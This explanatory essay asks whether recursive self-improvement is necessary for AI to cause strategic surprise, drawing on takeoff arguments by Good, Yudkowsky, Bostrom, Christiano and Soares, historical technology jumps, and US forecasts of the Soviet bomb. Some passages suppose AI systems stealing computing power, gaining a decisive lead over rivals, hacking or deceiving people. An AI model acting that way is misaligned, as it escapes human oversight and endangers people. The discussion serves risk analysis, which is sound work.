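# Is recursive self-improvement necessary for strategic surprise from AI?

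## What counts as strategic surprise, and how the claim can be tested

Strategic surprise occurs when an unexpected development invalidates core assumptions behind the plans of responsible decision makers and requires a major response from them. The idea comes from the study of war and intelligence, where the usual examples are Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and al-Qaeda's attacks of September 11, 2001. Security scholars now also apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). One view holds that AI will cause strategic surprise mainly through recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems improve AI systems and each improvement makes the next one faster or larger. The strict form of this view holds that AI cannot cause strategic surprise without the loop, though it may still bring a great deal of change. A government that accepts the strict view can reasonably watch for the loop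 alone.

A claim of necessity is easier to refute than to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) explains that, on the usual logic, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. Here p is "AI caused a strategic surprise" and q is "AI was recursively improving itself", so one clear strategic surprise without self-improvement would refute the claim in its general form. A surprise that did involve self-improvement would not prove the claim, since something else might have produced the same result. A self-improving AI that surprised nobody would not refute it either, because that would show only that self-improvement is not sufficient.

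Some researchers use "necessary" more loosely. *Theory*, a chapter on how to formulate necessity hypotheses, distinguishes a deterministic reading, which allows no exceptions, from one in which the condition is typically necessary. Someone who holds that strategic surprise from AI typically requires self-improvement can dismiss a single exception, but would find it harder to dismiss several dissimilar ones.

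The formal logic also has a known oddity. Taken literally, it makes every true statement a necessary condition of every other, so the sun's being made of gas is necessary for elephants' having four legs. People ordinarily mean that one thing depends on another. In this ordinary sense, the claim about AI is that the surprise came because of the loop and would not have come without it. A defender therefore cannot rescue the claim just by pointing out that somebody in the laboratory was using AI tools at the time.

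### What makes a surprise strategic

*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), from the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, reviews historical cases and then defines strategic surprise for technology. A technological development meets the definition if it unexpectedly and significantly overturns the main assumptions behind existing plans, changes a strategic domain, and therefore calls for a large response.

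Under this definition, the surprised party must be a decision maker who shapes overarching policy on the matter, so astonishment among journalists or the public does not count. Decision makers who were warned can still qualify, since they may have ignored the warnings or thought the event improbable. The event must deeply disrupt at least one domain, upsetting its existing balance and practices. Langan Riekhof and Lin consider weapons of mass destruction the clearest case, because the mere existence of such weapons makes adversaries rework plans and alliances. The response may involve a large shift of resources, new institutions or policy reform.

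The definition doesn't require a new invention. When the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962, American planners already knew the Soviet Union had such missiles, but they had not expected it to dare to put them there. The definition doesn't require an enemy either. Older accounts of strategic surprise assumed that someone intended it, but Langan Riekhof and Lin allow that a technology can overturn plans without anyone intending it to.

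They sort technological surprises by the stage in a technology's life at which the surprise arrives:

- Emergence: a scientific breakthrough overturns accepted understanding. Cold fusion would have done so, had it worked.
- Timing: an expected technology arrives much earlier than planners assumed. A quantum computer able to break today's encryption within a couple of years would be an example.
- Application: people put a technology to a use its makers did not intend, as soldiers in Ukraine did with hobby drones.
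- Diffusion: a technology spreads faster or further than norms and standards can follow. Facebook began as a system for college students and within a decade was a source of news in many countries.
- Later effects: consequences appear long after the invention, as with the printing press or asbestos.

They add a further category for effects that compound across several technologies, such as the internet combined with cheap computers and smartphones.

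The list gives some reason to doubt that self-improvement is necessary. Self-improvement would change how fast AI advances, so it bears most directly on emergence and timing. Even a technology that had stopped advancing could cause surprise through a new application, rapid adoption or a slow side effect. Langan Riekhof and Lin suspect that the greatest risks lie in unplanned applications and long-term disruption, more than in failures to forecast particular advances. This is only a presumption against the claim, and refuting it requires an actual case. Their leading example from AI is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Stanford University (2026) also singled it out in its account of a June meeting of experts on the subject.

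Langan Riekhof and Lin admit a weakness in the definition. If a surprise is strategic only when it warrants a major response, then policymakers partly decide which surprises qualify, which makes the label "somewhat discretionary". A government could keep an important change from counting by failing to respond to it, or make a minor one count by overreacting. In the argument about AI, a defender of the necessity claim can dismiss an apparent counterexample as an overreaction, and a critic can present a press release as a major response. The best protection is to ask for an expectation that somebody wrote down beforehand and a documented response that cost money, changed rules or held back a product.

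### Four degrees of AI involvement in AI research

Whether self-improvement led to a surprise depends on how the AI system was developed. Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how they are made. Developers first collect and clean a very large number of examples, mostly from the internet. In pre-training, the model processes these examples for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the model makes mistakes. Post-training then refines the model with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Finally, developers add software that lets the model search the web, run code or pursue a task over many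 steps. For most of the past decade, improvement came largely from bigger models with more data and computing power. Since early 2025, it has increasingly come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Human researchers can do all of this work, and progress made this way is called ordinary scaling.

At the lowest degree of involvement, AI contributes nothing to the research. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the company's early years, 2021 to 2023, in roughly this way, with people writing code and documents on laptops.

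In AI-assisted research, AI tools raise the output of human researchers, whether or not overall progress speeds up much. Anthropic's staff went from copying snippets of code out of chatbots to handing hours of work to agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments, because the tasks hardest to automate become bottlenecks.

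AI-attributable acceleration, a more demanding notion, is the part of any speedup in AI progress that AI's own work causes. The term appears in the safety document that Anthropic published with its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A laboratory may speed up because it hired more people or bought more chips, and neither is evidence of a feedback loop. Higher productivity is not enough to establish AI-attributable acceleration either. Anthropic expects that, with other factors constant, doubling the rate of progress would take far more than doubling staff or output per hour, because research effort has diminishing returns. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that growing automation is needed just to maintain the present pace.

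In full recursion, an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human researchers, and the successor can do the same. Anthropic's essay uses "recursive self-improvement" in this sense, and the company said in June 2026 that it had not reached this point.

Other writers use "recursive self-improvement" differently. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies it to any process in which AI contributes to AI research, producing better systems that contribute more. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, found the label "self-improvement" applied to things as modest as a model revising its own answer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) observes that the loosest definition, a technology that contributes to its own improvement, would fit almost any technology in human history, and warns against treating automation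 and acceleration as the same thing. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably bring an "intelligence explosion", meaning very rapid growth in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. In the growth models of Cunningham and colleagues, the explosion may not happen if new ideas become harder to find. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise makes self-amplification depend on whether each gain outweighs the rising difficulty of further progress.

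Testing whether recursive self-improvement is necessary for strategic surprise requires a clear distinction between self-improvement and lesser forms of AI involvement in research. If self-improvement requires a loop that makes each improvement faster or larger than it would otherwise have been, AI assistance alone does not qualify. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise points out that evidence of AI assisting research does not show that better AI reinforces the assistance, or that research has become autonomous enough to keep the process going. A surprise therefore counts against the necessity claim if it arose without AI help, or with help that had little effect on the pace of progress. A surprise that involved substantial acceleration from AI leaves the claim open, because the acceleration could be either the start of a loop or a one-time gain.

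A defender of the claim could widen "recursive self-improvement" to include AI assistance to human researchers. This would make the claim harder to refute but nearly empty. Researchers at leading companies now use AI agents every day, so every new model would count as self-improved, and nobody could tell whether self-improvement had caused a surprise or the tools had merely been in use when it happened.

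### Three versions of the claim

The necessity claim can be more or less sweeping, and a case that defeats one version may leave another standing.

1. The general version: self-improvement is necessary for any strategic surprise from AI.
2. The builders' version: self-improvement is necessary for strategic surprise that also catches the people building the systems.
3. The no-time version: self-improvement is necessary for strategic surprise that leaves rivals no time to respond.

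The general version of the claim is the easiest to refute. One case of strategic surprise from AI without recursive self-improvement would be enough, even if engineers had expected the development and only the government had not. Surprises that predate AI cannot refute a claim about AI, but they can show how much a surprise depends on the technology and how much on the people watching it.

The builders' version rests on a reasonable thought: developers know their own plans and see results months before outsiders do, so perhaps only a process they no longer control could exceed their expectations. Refuting it requires evidence that the builders themselves expected something other than what happened. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, gives a reason to doubt this version even without that evidence. It distinguishes the speed of AI progress from its continuity,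 since progress can be fast but predictable, or slow but with jumps, and it treats continuity as the measure of surprise. The jumps might come from an AI's discoveries about itself, but they might equally come from a new training method that people find, or from making a model large enough to do something smaller ones could not.

The no-time version concerns warning time, the interval between the first usable evidence of a development and when a response is needed. The case that self-improvement is necessary is strongest for this version. CeSIA links self-improvement to progress over days or hours, and to one developer pulling so far ahead that the others cannot catch up. Such a lead could amount to a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals. But CeSIA's chapter also lists other routes to a runaway lead, including an advantage in computing power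 and a fundamentally better training approach. This version is also the hardest to test, because leads that no rival can overcome are rare, and a few years of AI history without a counterexample would support it only weakly.

The general version implies the two narrower ones, so a counterexample to either of those also refutes the general version. But someone who gives up the general version because of one counterexample can still consistently believe that only self-improvement could surprise the builders or leave rivals helpless.

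### Five questions for each case

To decide which version a case bears on, one has to know five things about it.

1. Whom did it surprise, and what had they expected? The answer has to name decision makers with responsibility for the matter, and preferably an expectation on record from before the event. Memories of what "everyone thought" tend to improve afterwards.

2. Who had foreseen it? If researchers or forecasters had, the fault may lie in an institutional blind spot, a habit, assumption or organisational barrier that keeps available evidence from changing what decision makers expect. If the builders themselves had not, the case bears on the builders' version.

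3. What did it force? A large and costly response is what separates a strategic surprise from a startling piece of news.

4. Did AI help produce it, and what is the evidence? This is usually the weakest part of the record. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the most informative data, such as internal productivity measures and logs of code changes, belong to the laboratories, and much of the public evidence consists of reports by their own researchers, who have incentives to emphasise AI's contribution. A company could also have a reason to report a small contribution, if its safety rules attach duties to a large one. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, caution that scores on standard tests may not reflect how much research AI has really automated. They propose that companies and outside organisations track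 other things, including how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to capital. Until such figures are public, a company's statement that AI did or did not drive an advance is evidence from an interested party.

5. What would have given warning? Sometimes the signs were published and nobody in authority read them. Sometimes they existed only inside one company, and sometimes there were none until the thing had happened. The necessity claim is most plausible in that last situation, provided that self-improvement is the reason the signs were missing.

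## The argument that self-improvement is what makes AI surprising, and the replies

The idea that AI will catch people unprepared because it improves itself began with a short argument by I. J. Good in the 1960s. Later writers added claims about how fast self-improvement would happen and how large a lead it would give the first project to achieve it. Critics have disputed most of these claims, and some of the argument's best-known defenders have given up part of it.

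### How the argument runs

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) based the idea of an intelligence explosion on the fact that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities would also be better at designing machines. Good thought that a theory of the brain could partly explain the first of these machines, but he was uncertain how the later ones would work, writing "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, came closer to the question of surprise, saying that the arrival of superhuman intelligence "may still be a great surprise and a greater unknown". Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

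In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought this was likely, over weeks or hours rather than years.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made the argument more exact by asking what return an AI gets when it invests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He borrowed a number from nuclear physics, the multiplication factor *k*, which is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a uranium pile gives rise to. When *k* is below 1 the reaction dies out, and when it is above 1 the reaction grows. For AI this gives three cases:

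- Fizzle (*k* below 1): each gain is harder to get than the last. If ability grows only with the logarithm of effort, reinvesting the gains soon adds almost nothing.
- Combustion (*k* slightly above 1): AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. No single system contributes more than a tiny share of the progress, and people have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy would come to double in somewhere between a month and a year.
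- Explosion (*k* far above 1, with fast reinvestment): one system rewrites its own software or gets hold of more hardware, and is soon far more intelligent than its makers.

Yudkowsky defended the idea of an intelligence explosion mainly with evidence from human evolution. Natural selection has no foresight and its pressure on our ancestors was fairly steady, yet each step towards human intelligence does not seem to have taken ten times as long as the one before. He reasoned that if steady outside pressure produced steady gains, a mind that improved itself would gain intelligence faster as it became more intelligent. The evidence is thin because it comes almost entirely from one species, and Yudkowsky accepted that the difficulties of evolving intelligence may be quite different from those of engineering it. He expected each round of improvement to be short because the AI could find better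 algorithms, or rent or steal computing power, without waiting for a new chip factory.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) turned this into a theory of "takeoff", the passage from human-level AI to something far beyond it. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The duration affects which responses are feasible. Bostrom modelled the speed with a simple equation:

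rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

The rate of improvement is optimization power, the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, which is how hard the system is to improve. A self-improving AI adds its own effort to that of its developers, so optimization power grows as the AI improves. A fast takeoff would make it easier for one project to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If the takeoff lasts days and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader finishes before the rival starts.

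Put together, the argument has five steps:

1. A machine that is better than people at every intellectual task is better at designing machines.
2. Each improvement helps with the next, and returns do not shrink fast enough to stop the process.
3. Each round is short, because it needs only new software or computers that already exist.
4. AI therefore progresses faster than people can observe it and respond.
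5. A small lead grows into one that no rival can close.

### Where the surprise comes in

Only one of the five steps, the claim that progress outruns observation and response, is about surprise. The steps before it are reasons to expect very fast progress, and the step after it concerns who benefits. The argument can therefore show at most that self-improvement would be enough for surprise. The five steps don't rule out something else making AI progress faster than people could follow, which would surprise them just as much. In Bostrom's equation, for example, the rate of change also rises if people suddenly put much more effort into AI, or if somebody finds a method that makes the problem easier.

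Recent versions of the worry are also about relative speed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warns that self-improvement could speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside companies, and society's ability to understand and respond. The paper also warns that self-improvement could make the jump in ability between released models larger, leaving society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

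Speed alone does not make a process surprising, as Yudkowsky's own example of the uranium pile shows. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction. They pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time, and at each stage the neutron level rose and then flattened. After Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, the level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Anyone watching only the chart could reasonably have expected this rise to flatten like the earlier ones. Fermi predicted that it would not, because he understood the atoms in the pile.

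The pile's *k* was only 1.0006, and the reaction grew slowly because a small share of the neutrons emerged with a delay. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky's point was that nobody understands intelligence as well as Fermi understood uranium, so people who follow the trend in AI may get no warning that the next rise will keep going. He did not offer the pile as an argument by analogy. His point adds a premise about ignorance to the premise about speed, which matters because the Chicago reaction amplified itself without surprising the people running it.

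Yudkowsky had another reason to expect little warning. He thought a self-improving mind would either get stuck without outside help or break through into rapid growth, with only a narrow band between the two. Observers would then see a series of systems that stall, followed by one that grows rapidly. But he said he was very uncertain what signs of competence an AI would show as it improved. A reader of his 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*, who took the title to mean "foom without warning", commented that people might have years or decades of notice if the process cannot start until an AI can rewrite an AI textbook.

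### An illustration with doubling times

How much an AI capability changes between official reviews depends on both how fast it improves and how often officials review it. As an invented example, suppose that a capability doubles every four months and an official reviews it once a year. It doubles three times between reviews, growing 8-fold. If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to two months, it doubles six times and grows 64-fold. It also grows 64-fold if the doubling time stays at four months and the official reviews it only every two years. In general, growth between reviews is 2 to the power *T*/*D*, where *T* is the time between reviews and *D* is the doubling time, so halving the doubling time has the same effect as doubling the time between reviews.

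The two cases differ in what the official should have expected. An official who knows that the capability doubles every four months can work out that it will grow 64-fold in two years, and need not be surprised. But if the official expects 8-fold growth over the next year and the doubling time halves, the capability grows 64-fold and the forecast is wrong by a factor of eight. This supports the argument from self-improvement, because a feedback loop can change the growth rate and make an extrapolation wrong. However, a new training method or a sudden rise in spending could do the same.

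Governments also need time to respond. Suppose a 64-fold gain separates the first clear sign of danger from the point when a new law must be in force. The government has two years to pass the law if the doubling time is four months, and one year if it is two months. A law that takes eighteen months to pass would be ready in the first case but late in the second, even if the government watched the technology every day. In an extreme version of the loop, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit within eight months, and no fixed schedule of reviews or legislation could keep up. A real process would reach some limit first, but this is the case in which self-improvement shortens warning time the most.

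Speed, continuity and surprise are thus different things. Smooth progress can surprise someone who was not watching it or who expected it to level off, and an engineer who understands the mechanism may foresee a sudden jump. Continuity is therefore an imperfect measure of surprise, although CeSIA's chapter *1.6 Takeoff* uses it as one.

### Continuous progress that is still fast

The scenario Hanson defended in 2008 relied on computer emulations of human brains, and progress in machine learning has since made it look less relevant. According to blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side with a 2018 post called "Takeoff Speeds". Christiano still gave about a one-third chance of a fast takeoff, which he defined as the world economy doubling within one year before it has ever completed a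 doubling within four. Even a "slow" takeoff by this definition would be very rapid, because output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, roughly six times the recent rate.

Christiano expected AI to improve AI but questioned why it should be especially good at it. Making AI better is one of many things that people do, so he expected AI to overtake people at AI research at around the same time as at other work. He thought it would probably overtake them earlier at many tasks, and in 2022 he put the share of such tasks at 15 to 60 percent, though he called this a made-up range. He also expected that by the time AI had doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year elsewhere. On this view, the feedback starts well before takeoff and is gradual because people and machines do different parts of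 the same research.

If Christiano is right, a government that waits for a self-improvement loop may miss large changes that come before it. But he also expected fairly smooth trends that people could extrapolate, which would make surprise less likely. The institutions surprised would mostly be those that did not look at the trends or did not believe them.

### Jumps that do not need a loop

Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought AI progress would be much less continuous than Christiano did, but he came to a similar view on whether self-improvement was necessary. He took the main lesson of the self-improvement argument to be that a sufficiently smart AI would not stop near the human level, and he thought AI could become dangerous by another route. He wrote in 2022 that his big change of mind over the previous decade was accepting that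 people might fumble their way to extremely capable AI before it did much to improve itself.

Soares still expected sudden jumps, for a different reason. Natural selection carried humans past some threshold that chimpanzees did not cross, and humans then developed science and technology without redesigning their brains. Soares thought that AI training might cross a similar threshold, and that self-improvement would then add to the shock but not cause it. He also suspected that today's large and opaque models would be harder for an AI to improve than a cleanly designed program, so self-improvement might matter only after the most dangerous period was over. He conceded that he and Yudkowsky had perhaps conflated the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds. Yudkowsky has likewise acknowledged that AI based on deep learning advanced earlier and more generally than the view he had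 defended against Hanson implied.

In his 2013 scenario, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that solved protein structure prediction after its self-improvement was well under way. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a system designed by human researchers, largely solved that problem for single proteins in 2020, before AI had reached that stage.

Christiano saw no good evidence for the thresholds that Soares expected. AI systems were learning to program with much the same tools and styles as people, and he saw no sign of a critical point ahead. Humans are only one example, and nobody knows how much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees came from better brains and how much from the ability to pass on knowledge. The dispute matters a great deal for how much warning people would get, but less for whether self-improvement is necessary, because both men expected AI to have very large effects without first needing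 a self-contained loop of self-improvement.

The law professor Peter Salib rejects outright the claim that self-improvement is necessary for strategic surprise. His paper *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) mainly argues that a capable AI would have reason to fear its improved successor, much as people have reason to fear a capable AI. An AI that makes paper clips might build a stronger system to collect steel, and then find the new system dismantling its hardware. Copying its own goal into the successor might not help, because if the goal counts only the paper clips that each system makes itself, the two become competitors. Salib predicts that if the choice is left to AIs, progress will pause at roughly the human level, because an AI will grasp the danger before it knows how to make a successor safe.

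Whether or not that prediction is right, Salib states that self-improvement "is not a necessary condition for doom", since people might build dangerous superintelligent systems without AI's help. Less capable systems could also do great harm by hacking, deceiving people, or helping someone make a biological weapon. His claim is about catastrophe rather than strategic surprise. Decision makers may foresee a catastrophe and fail to prevent it, and a surprise may require a costly response without doing much damage. But his reasoning also applies to surprise if decision makers had planned on such systems arriving later or not at all. Salib also acknowledges that a self-improving AI could become steadily more dangerous and that people might notice too late or not at all.

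### Slow takeoffs and decisive leads

Self-improvement looks most important to the part of the argument that claims a small lead becomes decisive. In Yudkowsky's most extreme version, the leading project is only seven days ahead when its AI starts to improve itself. By the end, its technology is far ahead of its competitors', and it can shut them down or restrain them.

A lasting lead in AI requires fast growth, but it also depends on whether rivals can copy the leader's methods. Yudkowsky asked why, if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the country with the most knowledge does not pull further and further ahead. He answered that ideas cross borders, so China could grow faster than Australia by importing what others had already learned. Early humans did leave chimpanzees behind, because their genetic improvements could not spread to chimpanzees. Yudkowsky leaned towards a single winner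 in AI, but he thought the outcome might depend on policy, or on how much money and talent the leading project had. He also allowed that enormous returns to self-improvement would produce a single winner almost regardless of anything else.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that even a takeoff lasting years could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. A lead of a few months or years is a bigger advantage when technology moves faster, because more progress fits into it. With the invented numbers from before, a project six months ahead of its rival is 2.8 times as capable if capability doubles every four months, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every two. The calculation is the same whatever caused the doubling time to fall.

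Kokotajlo's argument weakens the link between a decisive lead and a takeoff over days, but it leaves the link between such a lead and self-improvement partly intact. Something still has to make progress fast enough for a few months to matter that much, and a feedback loop is an obvious candidate. Being 8 times as capable on some measure also may not be enough to prevail over every rival, since that would depend on what the capability could do in practice.

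### Wonder weapons

Defence analysts have raised the possibility of a sudden lead without relying on a theory of self-improvement. In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND, an American policy research organisation, told a US Senate subcommittee about five national security problems that might arise from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The first was that AGI might give its first owner a large advantage through the "sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" (Mitre 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). His example was an AI so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyber defences that it allowed a "splendid first cyber strike".

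Mitre asked what the government would do if a leading company announced a forthcoming model that could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent in the field. This would be a strategic surprise if officials had planned on anything less, and it could upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. The testimony does not mention self-improvement, and the scenario doesn't depend on it. Once a company has one model that good, it can run as many copies as its computing power allows. The company might then use them to build better AI, but that self-improvement would result from the surprise rather than cause it.

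The other problems Mitre identified include a general shift in military power as armed forces adopt AGI, and a "malicious mentor" that guides non-experts in making dangerous weapons. Both could come from the spread of a finished technology. He urged the government to plan for several contingencies, including China getting ahead through a technological surprise.

Listing these possibilities is not evidence that any of them will happen. Mitre also did not explain why a wonder weapon would emerge suddenly. A defender of the necessity claim could reply that only self-improvement would make it sudden, and that ordinary research would give plenty of notice. The history of technology offers a partial check on that reply.

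### How often technologies have jumped

The research group AI Impacts looked for past cases in which a technology leapt far ahead of its earlier trend. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers collected around ninety suggestions, partly by asking on social media, offering a reward and searching online for abrupt-looking graphs. They then chose measures for which they could find data. For the cotton gin, for instance, they might use the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day.

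They expressed the size of each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is worth 95 years. The researchers called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. They called it robust if they judged that it clearly departed from an established trend, since it is not very remarkable for a point to miss a line drawn through sparse or noisy data.

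AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. It found 88 jumps of at least ten years, of which 39 were large. Far fewer survived the test of robustness. Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust:

| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
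| SS *Great Eastern*, late 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
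| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

None of these technologies designed its own successors, so a very large jump does not require self-improvement. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain such jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound on how common the jumps are. About a third of the 38 trends had a large and robust jump at some point, and the share among technologies in general is probably lower. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years.

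The choice of measure and curve also affects the result. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships are expected to grow linearly or exponentially. British warships had been growing along an even steeper curve, and against that curve the jump is only 11 or 13 years. The first transatlantic telegraph was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Jumps were more common in single features, such as the size of an object, than in measures of overall performance. The study's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years. This supports Christiano's expectation of smooth progress, though it rests on only two trends, both from before today's general-purpose models.

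Several of the jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes gradually became faster and flew further, but they could not speed up Atlantic crossings until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were far faster than ships, so the speed record jumped. Ballistic missiles caused a similar jump, because a missile must travel extremely fast to cover an intercontinental distance. A sudden AI wonder weapon could arise in this way if a model's skills improved steadily until they were good enough to carry out an entire attack.

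Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have forecast the missile jump, so a break in one trend need not surprise anyone who follows the underlying trend. Nor does every jump have strategic consequences. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years, while nuclear weapons had far greater consequences. Explosives had become about four times as powerful for their weight over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were more than two thousand times as powerful for their weight as the best earlier explosives. Grace links that jump to a newly discovered physical process, a threshold amount of material and a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

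## The Soviet atomic bomb in 1949 and Sputnik in 1957

The United States made the largest jump on AI Impacts' list, the leap in explosive power in 1945. Four years later the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb. American officials knew the weapon well but had misjudged when the Soviets would have it. In October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. American intelligence had largely foreseen the launch, but it still shocked the American public. Both shocks depended heavily on what Americans had assumed about the Soviet Union and about themselves.

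### The official dates for a Soviet bomb

The best-known forecast is *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a memorandum that Rear Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), sent to President Harry Truman on 6 July 1948. Hillenkoetter gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. The intelligence staffs of the State Department and the armed forces agreed, as did the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of American nuclear weapons.

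The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, about ten months before the earliest of these dates and three years and ten months before the most probable one. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that the bomb came at least five years ahead of intelligence estimates. They cite this same memorandum, but its dates do not support that figure. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* understates the gap as "nearly three years". Burr (2019), in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*, gives a range of one to four years, which is close to what the memorandum implies.

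The 1948 dates belong to a series. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, and Burr (2009), introducing a set of declassified documents, trace how the forecast moved:

| Date of estimate | Earliest date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
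| July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 20 September 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

Steury observes that the forecasts became more precise and less accurate. The analysts issued the last one three weeks after the test. By then an American aircraft had collected radioactive dust over the Pacific, and Hillenkoetter had told Truman that an atomic explosion in Asia was one possible cause. Burr blames the analysts' isolation from scientific intelligence. Secrecy probably contributed, since Hillenkoetter noted in the CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949) that very few people had received the news.

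### Why the analysts expected a slow programme

The forecasts relied heavily on estimates of the Soviet uranium supply. The United States controlled most of the world's high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2 percent. Britain and the United States had also taken control of foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment. According to Steury, analysts assumed these restrictions were working, and therefore that Soviet plants must be short of what they needed. They took their figures for Soviet uranium reserves from prewar geological surveys, but by 1946 the Soviet Union was mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

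They did have indirect evidence. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, had begun making very pure calcium and sending it east. Chemists can use such calcium to extract uranium metal from its ore. By January the factory was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to make 60 tons of uranium metal. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons of such calcium a year, and there was no plausible non-nuclear use for 30 tons a month. Lowenhaupt's 1967 insider account, *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, describes how the CIA then obtained the shipping papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for a uranium factory near Moscow. In his view, the only possible conclusion was that the Soviet Union was at least trying to build a large reactor to make plutonium for weapons.

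In June 1947 the analysts worked out that the calcium pointed to two such reactors, but by their estimate the Soviet Union had too little uranium for a project of that size. The calcium was a good reason to think the estimate was too low. They kept it anyway, and concluded that the programme was going badly and had at most a small pilot reactor. In 1948 Hillenkoetter raised the uranium estimate and, with it, the number of bombs expected by 1955, but he still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first bomb.

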